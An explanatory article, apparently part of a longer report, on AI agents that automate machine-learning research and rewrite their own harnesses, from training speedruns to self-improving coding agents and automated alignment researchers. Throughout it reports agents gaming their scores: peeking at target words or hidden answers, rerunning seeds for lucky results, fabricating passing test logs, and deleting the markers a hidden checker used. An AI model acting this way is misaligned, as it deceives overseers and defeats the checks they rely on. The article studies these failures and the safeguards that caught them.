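People had to work hard to keep the scores that way. During development, Si and colleagues' models changed nanoGPT several times so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then froze the evaluation settings and made the final test reveal one word at a time. Prime Intellect had seen agents stop runs early and vary the number of repetitions until a result passed its statistical test. It later fixed the number of repetitions at eight and prevented agents from controlling the random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a run. After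 that, another model checked for cheating every hour and found none.

Such a score can show that one program trains a small model faster than another, but not that the same change would help a model a thousand times larger. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that speedrun methods work at larger scales, and Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas work on larger models or other data.

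### The best of many noisy runs

Even a score obtained without cheating varies by chance, and an agent that tries many ideas can mistake this variation for progress. Suppose a training program produces models with a true accuracy of 50%, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. An agent tests 100 changes to the program, one at a time, and none has any effect. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent's best score will be about 55%, an apparent gain of 5 points. With 10 attempts the false gain would be about 3 points, and with 1,000 about 6.5.

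The researchers can expose the error by retraining the winning version with new random seeds and testing it on new, held-out questions. Its score will then average 50%, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't repeat. New seeds alone are not enough, because the version may have won partly by happening to suit the old questions, and it would suit them again.

Usually some changes help, which makes the false gains harder to see. Suppose the true effects of the 100 changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise is still 2 points. The variances add to 1 + 4 = 5, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 points. The best score will be about 5.6 points above the starting level. True effects make up a fifth of the variance, so on average only a fifth of that gain is real, and a held-out test would show a gain of about 1.1 points.

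The same 100 runs can achieve more if the agent tests fewer ideas. With 25 changes and four runs of each, averaging halves the noise to 1 point. The best average will then be only about 2.8 points above the starting level, down from 5.6, but half of that is real, so the real gain rises from 1.1 points to 1.4. This helps explain why careful repetition separated the strong models from the weak ones in the speedruns. In 62 of about 100 speedruns, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on the slightly exaggerated figure in its instructions, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

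In 42 runs, the agent found that two runs with the same seed also differ, though by much less than runs with different seeds. Comparing two programs on the same seed therefore removes most of the noise without extra compute.

To allow for chance, Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the average error over eight runs is below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. A program whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand times, which implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013. The best of 100 single runs of such a program would have an error of about 3.2767 and would seem to pass easily. The eight-run rule rejects nearly all such programs, but it limits the chance of error only for each submission separately. An agent that submitted 100 of them would still have a 10% chance of getting at least one accepted, and only a rerun with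 new seeds would reveal the mistake.

In the CIFAR-10 contest, Fable 5 did the same kind of selection on purpose with its altered copies, which differed only in the machine they happened to run on. People removed the exploits from its best program and ran it 200 times to grade it. Agents can also make this mistake unintentionally, and reruns were again reported as gains in Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method.

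Selection affects Si and colleagues' results too. Their 69.4% was the best of 500 ideas, and each idea's score was the highest accuracy the model reached during training. If repeated runs of one idea differed by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 500 equally good ideas would score about 3 points above its true average. That is far too little to explain a rise of 21 points over the starting program, but it is more than the 0.6 points separating the winner from the best student, whose score was also the best of many. Selection doesn't explain the whole advantage of search either. On nanoGPT, search did clearly better from the second batch on than drawing the same number of independent ideas from GPT-5 and keeping the best.

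A held-out test stays reliable only while nobody uses it to choose between versions. If the agent with the 100 useless changes could see every version's held-out score and keep the highest, the false gain of 5 points would return. An agent that runs for days and can request a score at any time therefore needs a second test that it never sees, and somebody outside the loop has to hold that test.

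## Agents that rewrite their own code and keep what scores better

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which developers call the harness. The harness determines what the model reads before each step, which tools it can use, how many attempts it makes and which result it submits. An agent that can write software can also edit its own harness, so the loop from the speedruns can run on the agent itself, changing its code and keeping the changes that raise its score.

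The idea of a program that rewrites its own code predates language models. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility (recounted in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). Practical AI systems cannot produce such proofs, so recent systems test each change instead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

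*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single coding agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.

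A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. High scorers are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance, which lets the search recover after scores drop. The best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, had two ancestors that scored below their parents.

Many of the changes were ordinary software engineering. The original editing tool could only overwrite a whole file, so the model had to reproduce everything it wanted to keep. A later version replaced one exact piece of text, and made no change if that text was missing or appeared more than once. Other agents gained the ability to view only part of a file, or to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose among them.

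The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was almost a third smaller, as one would expect after choosing the best of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench score comes from tasks that also guided the search, so it has not been corrected for this effect.

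Transfer tests are better evidence that the changes were useful. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%. When the researchers replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

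The system never changed its language model's weights, and it could not edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions might also rewrite the model's training program, but a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks even without that.

### A perfect score without a solution

Some agents invented test results. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes an agent that made up a log of its unit tests running and passing, although it had never run them. The model then read the false log as part of its input, and the agent went on as if its code had passed.

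The researchers set the system to work on this problem. They had the harness write markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that only pretended to use a tool tended to copy the markers into its ordinary text, where a checking program could find them. The system could not see the checking program. Each agent attempted three tasks, with a maximum average score of 2 points.

One agent scored 1.67 with real countermeasures, in a lineage that tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the code that wrote the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so it could keep inventing results without the checker detecting them.

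The agent did this by editing the code that produced the checker's evidence, without editing or reading the checker itself. This raised b, the rate in the earlier rule at which the checker accepts wrong answers. Hiding the checking program still helped, since Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming when it was visible. They caught this case because the archive records every change to the code.

### AIDE²: eight days, seven accepted rewrites

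*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which one agent rewrites another, the inner agent. The inner agent receives a working program, a number to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries one modification after another, guided by a public score, and then submits one program. The system scores this program on private data that the inner agent never sees.

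The inner agent's grade is its average private score on a set of tasks in machine-learning engineering, algorithm design and improving other agents' harnesses. An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the current best version. The rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite cannot win by using more resources.

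The private data affected which rewrites the system kept. In three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current version on the public score.

In the main run, which lasted eight days without human intervention, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

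These grades also determined which versions were kept, so luck can inflate them. The seven rewrites added an average of 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so some of the seven may have raised the score only by luck. The researchers therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. In the table, versions 47 and 85 are the agents accepted at those steps.

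| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | WeatherBench 2 (weather simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-tuned agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

Version 85 beat the starting version on all four. Its lead over the human-tuned agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the human-tuned agent did no better than the starting version. The two are practically equal on FML-Bench, and they differ by about one standard error on MLE-Bench. The weather result looks impressive because none of the selection tasks resembled the weather task, but it comes from that single task, with three runs per agent. Version 85 found nearly the same solution in all three runs,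 while the human-tuned agent found a comparable one in at most one.

Many of the system's changes affect how the agent spends its budget. The starting version put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, and some runs ended because the prompt became too long for the model. Version 85 uses a short summary instead, which made prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of runs on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same money buys more attempts. The starting version also always built on its best program so far. Version 85 divides its attempts among five styles, from conservative to aggressive, and regularly continues the best program in a different style.

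Version 85 has an added penalty meant to stop it from submitting a program with a lucky score. When the researchers replayed the runs, they found that the penalty had never changed which program the agent chose.

Here too, the language model's weights stayed the same. On some tasks the harness matters as much as the choice of model. With a budget of $20 per run, Google's small Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench using version 85 of the harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 using the starting version. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did not clearly do better with version 85 than with the starting version, so a better harness does not always help a strong model.

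The rewrites also seem to have reduced score gaming. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small GPU programs, judged by a timing test, and then used those programs in real training runs. They counted a case as gaming if the program crashed during training or kept less than half of its measured speed-up. The rate was 55% for the starting version, 32% for version 85 and 39% for the human-tuned agent. The last two figures differ by only three of the 38 cases. The fall from 55% is larger, though the researchers don't know which rewrites caused it.

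### Is the improved agent a better improver?

An agent can become better at research tasks without becoming better at improving agents. To test whether self-improvement is recursive, researchers have to give an old and a new improver the same starting agent, budget and scoring, then compare the gains. The improvement is recursive if the new improver produces a larger gain.

Progress need not accelerate even if each generation is better at improving the next. Suppose the first generation of improvements adds 10 points, and each later generation adds r times as much as the one before. Progress accelerates only if r stays above 1. If every improver is 20% better than its predecessor, but the remaining improvements yield 40% less for the same skill, then r = 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. Each gain is then smaller than the last, and the total never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.72), or about 36 points.

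AIDE²'s main run could not show recursive gain under the definition used here, because the improver never changed. The outer agent was always Weco's human-tuned agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and it was improving a different agent. Weco calls the process recursive in a looser sense, because each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next.

Weco then ran what it calls an ignition test. Version 47 and the human-tuned agent each took the outer role in three runs of 50 steps, and both began by rewriting version 47. The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the human-tuned agent. Version 47 came close to its final grade in about 20 steps, and the human-tuned agent in about 40. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to settle which is better. The result suggests that the system can produce an agent roughly as good at this job as the one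 that produced it, which falls short of recursive gain.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the improved agents write the next versions. As a control, Zhang and colleagues had the starting agent write every modification, and progress soon levelled off, which is indirect evidence that the evolved agents were better at improving agents. The researchers also argue that a higher coding score should mean better self-modification, since modifying an agent is a coding task. But *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to an agent's potential for further improvement. They instead estimate that potential from the scores of all the agent's descendants.

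*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure written by people to turn test results into ideas for changes. A hyperagent can also rewrite that procedure. The researchers let hyperagents evolve on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then froze the part that makes improvements and gave it 50 attempts to produce a good grader of solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task new to it.

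The median gain was 0 both for the starting improver and for improvers taken from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the two earlier tasks. The evolved hyperagents gained 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all of that gain came from the evolved improver, which gained 0.62 even when it began with the original problem-solving code. The evolved hyperagents had added a memory for conclusions from earlier rounds and a record of which changes had helped.

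This is the best evidence of recursive gain from these systems, but the size of the gain is misleading. The initial graders scored 0 because they did not answer in the required format, so part of the rise came from fixing the format. The advantage of earlier experience also shrank with time. After 200 rounds of modifying themselves on the new task, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues state that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

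### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

All these systems got their right answers from outside the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the benchmarks' test suites, AIDE² used private data with fixed scoring programs, and the hyperagents used conference decisions, robot simulations and experts' grades. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AIDE² had to define what makes an agent better, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes both as work on automatically verifiable tasks.

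A system that can alter its own evaluation can raise its score more easily that way than by improving. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981, could revise its own rules and rated each rule by its usefulness. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, one rule raised its rating almost to the maximum by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

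The separation in AIDE² was also incomplete. The hidden scoring script for one task had a bug that crashed the whole evaluation if a single test case failed, and version 85 includes a patch that prevents this. The patch was a legitimate repair, but code written by the loop had changed how a hidden evaluation ran, and a harmful patch might have got through the same way. Part of the rise in the grade may also come from the repaired scoring and not from better research, although this would not affect the four outside benchmarks.

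It is safest to run the evaluator where the agent has no write access, and to have it collect its own evidence instead of reading the agent's logs. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest adding a part that no agent can modify and that can halt the rest of the system.

However, University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) points out that with a fixed evaluator, improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the evaluator can test for. The developers then need harder tests, but if they let the agents write them, the agents regain influence over their own scores.

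## Anthropic's automated researchers on learning from a weak teacher

Even an evaluator that agents can't tamper with needs right answers, and people may not be able to supply them for work they can't judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore look for ways to train a strong model with help from a less able supervisor. In 2026, a team at Anthropic gave this problem to AI agents. The agents' methods were not allowed to use right answers, but every attempt was scored against a hidden set of them.

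### Weak-to-strong supervision and its measure

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study the problem with existing models. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a large one stands in for the system that the supervisor can't fully judge. The researchers train the small model on true labels and then use it to label new examples, many of which it gets wrong. They train the large model, the student, on these flawed labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on true labels to find out how well the student could have done.

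The measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher).

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on true labels 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and that copy, so the result is 0.75. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, gets 0. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

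A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot in earlier training, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. Random mistakes in the labels also tend to cancel out, as they did when a model trained on its own majority votes. But if the teacher approves every long answer, its mistakes follow a pattern, and the student can learn that pattern along with the task.

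Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always beat their teachers, though often not by much. On 22 language tasks, the largest student with the smallest teacher typically recovered about 25% of the gap. An extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. With a very weak teacher, their accuracy on this task often rose at first and then fell, as they began to copy the teacher's errors.

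### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on the problem. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion adjustable numbers, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Some test questions came from the same collections as the training data, and others came from different ones.

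Each agent had an isolated workspace with basic training code. It chose its own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code with the other agents. The researchers removed all true labels from the workspaces. To learn how well a method worked, an agent sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the performance gap recovered. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

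Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a cumulative 800 hours. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had more freedom and more time than the researchers. They could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones, and their 800 hours were about seven times what two people work in seven eight-hour days. With more time, people might have scored well above 0.23. One of the agents' simplest methods scored 0.68, and it resembles one of the four methods the researchers had tuned, training on the teacher's confident labels. The agents' version trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, and then on all of them with smaller updates.

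The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents used the test scores to choose among their methods, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The measure also magnifies small gains in accuracy that are due to chance. If the gap between the teacher and the copy trained on true labels is 20 points, one point of accuracy gained by chance adds 0.05. Still, going from 0.23 to 0.97 would take a gain of about 15 points, far more than is likely to happen by chance.

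### How two of the methods work

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's internal activity and the consistency of the strong model's answers when the two options swap places.

The method shows the strong model each pair of answers in both orders. It then uses contrast-consistent search to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives confident and opposite verdicts for the two orders. The search needs no labels, but it doesn't show which verdict means "better", so the method chooses the reading that agrees with the teacher on most examples.

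Next, it trains the student mostly on examples where the pattern and the teacher agree. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the pattern is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 45% of the examples and both are wrong on 10%. They agree on 55%, and about 82% of those labels are right, which is more accurate than either source alone.

The method then improves the student without labels. It makes small random changes to the student's adjustable numbers and moves in the direction that raises a score. Let p be the student's probability that the first answer in a pair is better, and q the same probability after the answers swap places. The score for the pair is

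(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|.

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. A student that gives 0.8 and then 0.2 is consistent, since it prefers the same answer both times, and scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. One that gives 0.8 both times favours whichever answer comes first and scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A student that always gives 0.5 scores 0. The method repeats the whole procedure with 16 random seeds and averages the resulting models' answers, leaving out the most extreme.

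Like a majority vote, this score measures agreement, not correctness. A student that always preferred the longer answer with complete certainty would get a perfect score of 1, so the teacher's labels have to point the student towards the right task before this stage begins.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) showed how easily contrast-consistent search and similar techniques can find the wrong pattern. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most techniques fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, all but one type of technique sorted them more by political leaning than by truth. The researchers did not test methods that use a weak teacher, whose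 guidance might help to exclude such patterns. But adding labelled examples from an easier task, which offers similar guidance, helped only some of the time.

Another of the agents' methods scored 0.78. It treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. Before any training, it prompts the strong model to pick the better answer, using several wordings and both orders of the answers. This gives an initial prediction and shows how stable it is. The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples, based on the teacher's confidence, the strong model's prediction and its stability, and whether the two models agree.

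Bayes' rule combines the opinion with the label. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 30% chance of being better, and the teacher chooses A. If the teacher is right on 60% of such examples, the odds in favour of A are

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.64,

or a probability of 39%, so B remains more likely. If the teacher is right on 90% of them, the odds are 3.9 and the probability is 79%. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. Its predictions then replace the strong model's first opinion, and the method recalculates the labels and trains again, for two rounds in all.

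### Why different starting directions helped

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), mentions directions such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) and reweighting the training data. A second team of nine, given no directions, progressed more slowly and ended at almost three times the human result, well short of 0.97.

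Copies of one model with the same information tend to start with the same idea. Suppose each direction has a 20% chance of containing a very good method. If nine agents each explore a different direction, the chance that at least one direction contains such a method is 87% (1 − 0.8⁹). If all nine explore the same direction, the chance stays at 20%, however thoroughly they search it.

Wen and colleagues measured the variety of the agents' ideas. They had Claude sort the ideas into eleven families, such as data filtering and self-training, and then calculated the Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different one. Variety stayed high in the team with directions but soon collapsed in the other team, where many agents chose self-training. The comparison involved only one team of each kind, so chance may account for part of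 the difference.

In early trials, agents did worse with more detailed guidance. A list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance led to much slower progress, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow, which pushed them into full training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea with a small experiment.

A follow-up study found no benefit from varied starting points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. For one of these, complying with disguised harmful requests, they compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. In some teams all five agents started from the same human idea, in others each agent had a different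 one, and the rest received none. The three kinds performed about equally well. The teams with five ideas began with more varied methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Starting ideas may matter less when the obvious approach already works well, as it may have here, than when agents get stuck on a mediocre one.

### Other tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether maths solutions and computer programs were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in coding. It relied heavily on the judgements the strong model made before training, which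 were much less accurate for code.

A trial on a production model was less successful. The team applied the method based on Bayes' rule to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which answers people found helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels usefully. The researchers suspect that their way of asking for these preferences was too simple, because the model had to choose A or B without reasoning first. They tried only one method, so it is unclear whether others would work at that scale.

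Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the specific data and models they were developed on. This matters more for weak-to-strong supervision than for a speedrun. A faster way to train nanoGPT is still a record even if it doesn't work on other models, but a method for supervising without right answers is useful only for problems whose right answers nobody has.

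### Score gaming

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. They tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance and, in one extreme case, used it to train the next. They found shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data that predicted the labels without using the teacher or the strong model's abilities. They also obtained some of the hidden test answers.

The measure is especially easy to misread in such cases. A high value should mean that a student learned a lot from a poor teacher, but the value can be just as high if the right answers came from somewhere else. Testing on a different set of questions doesn't always expose this, since some of the shortcuts worked there too. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the agents' search and kept mathematics and coding for the transfer tests. Although the agents developed the method on chat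 answers, the 0.94 in mathematics could still be partly due to shortcuts in the data.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours, which would have left the agents with very little feedback. The team detected and disqualified the offending entries. Anthropic concludes that people must inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

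Chen and colleagues built in more safeguards. A second AI model read each program before it ran, and the agents never saw the test questions. After the runs, the team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the team notes that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

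### Is gradable research already practical?

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded. They add that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

The follow-up study supports the first conclusion. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten kinds of bad behaviour. All ten also improved on a benchmark the agents had never used, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven kinds for which 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. But the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The comparison is therefore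 better evidence that agents can easily try many methods than that they have better ideas.

The choice of benchmark largely determined whether the agents' work was useful, which is good evidence that evaluations are also a bottleneck. In one run, Chen and colleagues scored the agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which text that a model is processing contains instructions it should ignore. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it widened the gap by 12% on one and closed 2% of it on the other. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore used three to five benchmarks for each problem and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. For example, results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

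Even a combined score can stop being informative. Chen and colleagues had another AI model test some of the trained models for deception in open-ended conversations. The untrained model scored 7.5 (lower is better). A model from the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1, one from the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winner had a higher benchmark score than the middle model but was not measurably less deceptive. The comparison covers few methods, so the researchers can't tell whether the benefit had levelled off.

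If evaluation is the bottleneck, it limits how much automation can speed up a whole project. Suppose a team spends two months designing an evaluation and two months searching for a method that does well on it. Cutting the search to five days makes the project less than twice as fast. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their tests hard to exploit, for example by balancing right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, but the agents still found weaknesses.

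The second conclusion also assumes that researchers can devise a good score for the important problems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, dispute this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that alignment research depends on judgements for which no clear test exists. For example, nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause serious harm in order to find out whether it would. Researchers have to use indirect tests and decide how much those tests reveal.

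### From gradable to ungradable work

Wen and colleagues suggest that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would also help with such work. Developers could use people's imperfect judgements of research as the weak teacher's labels, and train a strong model on them that judges research better than those people do. The model's judgements could then guide automated researchers. Anthropic's example is training Claude to scope research projects.

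The idea is coherent because the agents needed true labels to find out which methods worked, but the methods themselves train a student without them. If a method worked everywhere, researchers could use labels to find it in one field and then apply it in fields that have no labels. The chat results make this more plausible, since no program can check which of two answers people will prefer. However, people could still provide an answer key by comparing the answers themselves.

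Without true labels, nobody can train the comparison model in the formula, so nobody can calculate the performance gap recovered. In the coding test, the researchers had the right answers, so they knew that the second method had failed. Without those answers, they might have ended up with a confident judge that was worse than its teacher and been unable to tell. Researchers may also need labels to choose the transferred methods' settings, if they base that choice on scores.

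Bowkis and colleagues make this argument in general terms. Developers can train a model on a task that is easy to score and hope that its skill carries over to one that isn't. To confirm that the skill carried over, they need either a theory that reliably predicts when it will or a way to evaluate the second task, which they lacked to begin with.

Human judgement of research may also be a worse teacher than the small Qwen model, which had learned from true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis in which the student's performance depends heavily on how accurate the teacher is and how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy. If reviewers approve well-written bad proposals as often as well-written good ones, their labels can't help the student tell the two apart, and it has to rely on what it already knows.

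That knowledge may also be harder to draw out of future models. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models had learned from human-written text, which already contained human-level answers to the test tasks. Knowledge that no person has written down may be less accessible. Future models may also be better at predicting what human judges would say than current models are at copying a smaller model's mistakes, so they could learn to give those predictions instead of their own best judgement.

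Researchers can test part of the suggestion. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using tasks that experts can judge reliably and non-experts can't, with the experts' verdicts as the ground truth. In a weak-to-strong version, researchers would train the student on non-experts' judgements of research proposals, then score it against hidden expert verdicts. Success would show that a method can improve on flawed human judgements of research, at least where experts know the answer.

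## Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a new training method

Even with a reliable score, agents may not find a good new method. In October 2026, Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. Owen and Bye gave two models a strong existing training method to improve on and compared the models' gains with the paper's. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most about a third of the paper's gain, and Claude Fable 5 almost none.

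The models had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model learns by reviewing its own mistakes. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues published the method in January 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

### How a model can correct itself in hindsight

Unit tests usually reduce each attempt at a program to a single reward. Group-relative policy optimisation then adjusts every word of a failed program in the same direction, even if only one was wrong. But running the program often provides more information than this reward. If a program divides by zero, for example, the error message includes the faulty line and the input that caused the crash.

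SDPO uses this extra information by having one model act as both student and teacher. The student answers the question. The teacher then receives the question along with the feedback, and calculates the probability of each word in the student's answer. This step takes little compute because the teacher doesn't have to write its own answer.

In one of the paper's examples, the student has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It uses range(1, n + 1), which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Most of the program looks as good to the teacher as it did to the student, but the "+ 1" now looks wrong. The adjustment for each word is

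log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

Suppose the student gives the "+ 1" a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 10%. The adjustment is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so training makes the "+ 1" less likely. For a word that both give 95%, the adjustment is zero. The method makes the same comparison for the 100 most likely words at each position, so it can also raise the probability of a word the student didn't write.

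The student gradually learns to answer as the teacher would, without seeing the feedback. Since the two share their adjustable numbers, the teacher improves as well. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the student eventually became more accurate than the teacher had been at the start.

### The feedback it still needs

Without feedback, the teacher and the student would be the same model reading the same text. Their probabilities would be equal, so every adjustment would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Despite its name, self-distillation of this kind depends on an external signal.

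The signal comes in two forms. One is the environment's output, such as an error message or a failed test. The other is a solution the model wrote in another attempt at the same problem, which had to pass the tests to count as correct. After 60 steps of training on programming problems, accuracy was 39.9% with environment output alone, 42.6% with the model's own solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may not learn from uninformative or misleading feedback.

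The main test used Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion adjustable numbers, on 131 recent programming-contest problems. Before this training, the model solved 27.9% of them. An improved version of group-relative policy optimisation raised this to 41.2%, and SDPO raised it to 48.8%. SDPO also reached the older method's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Its advantage was smaller on science questions and tool use, where it averaged 70.2% against the older method's 66.6%. In those tests the environment returned only a score, so the model's successful attempts served as feedback.

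Error messages can also show a model what to change on problems it has never solved, where pass-or-fail rewards give it nothing to learn from. The researchers tested this on nine problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. SDPO solved one of the nine problems after 321 attempts, and the other approaches never solved it.

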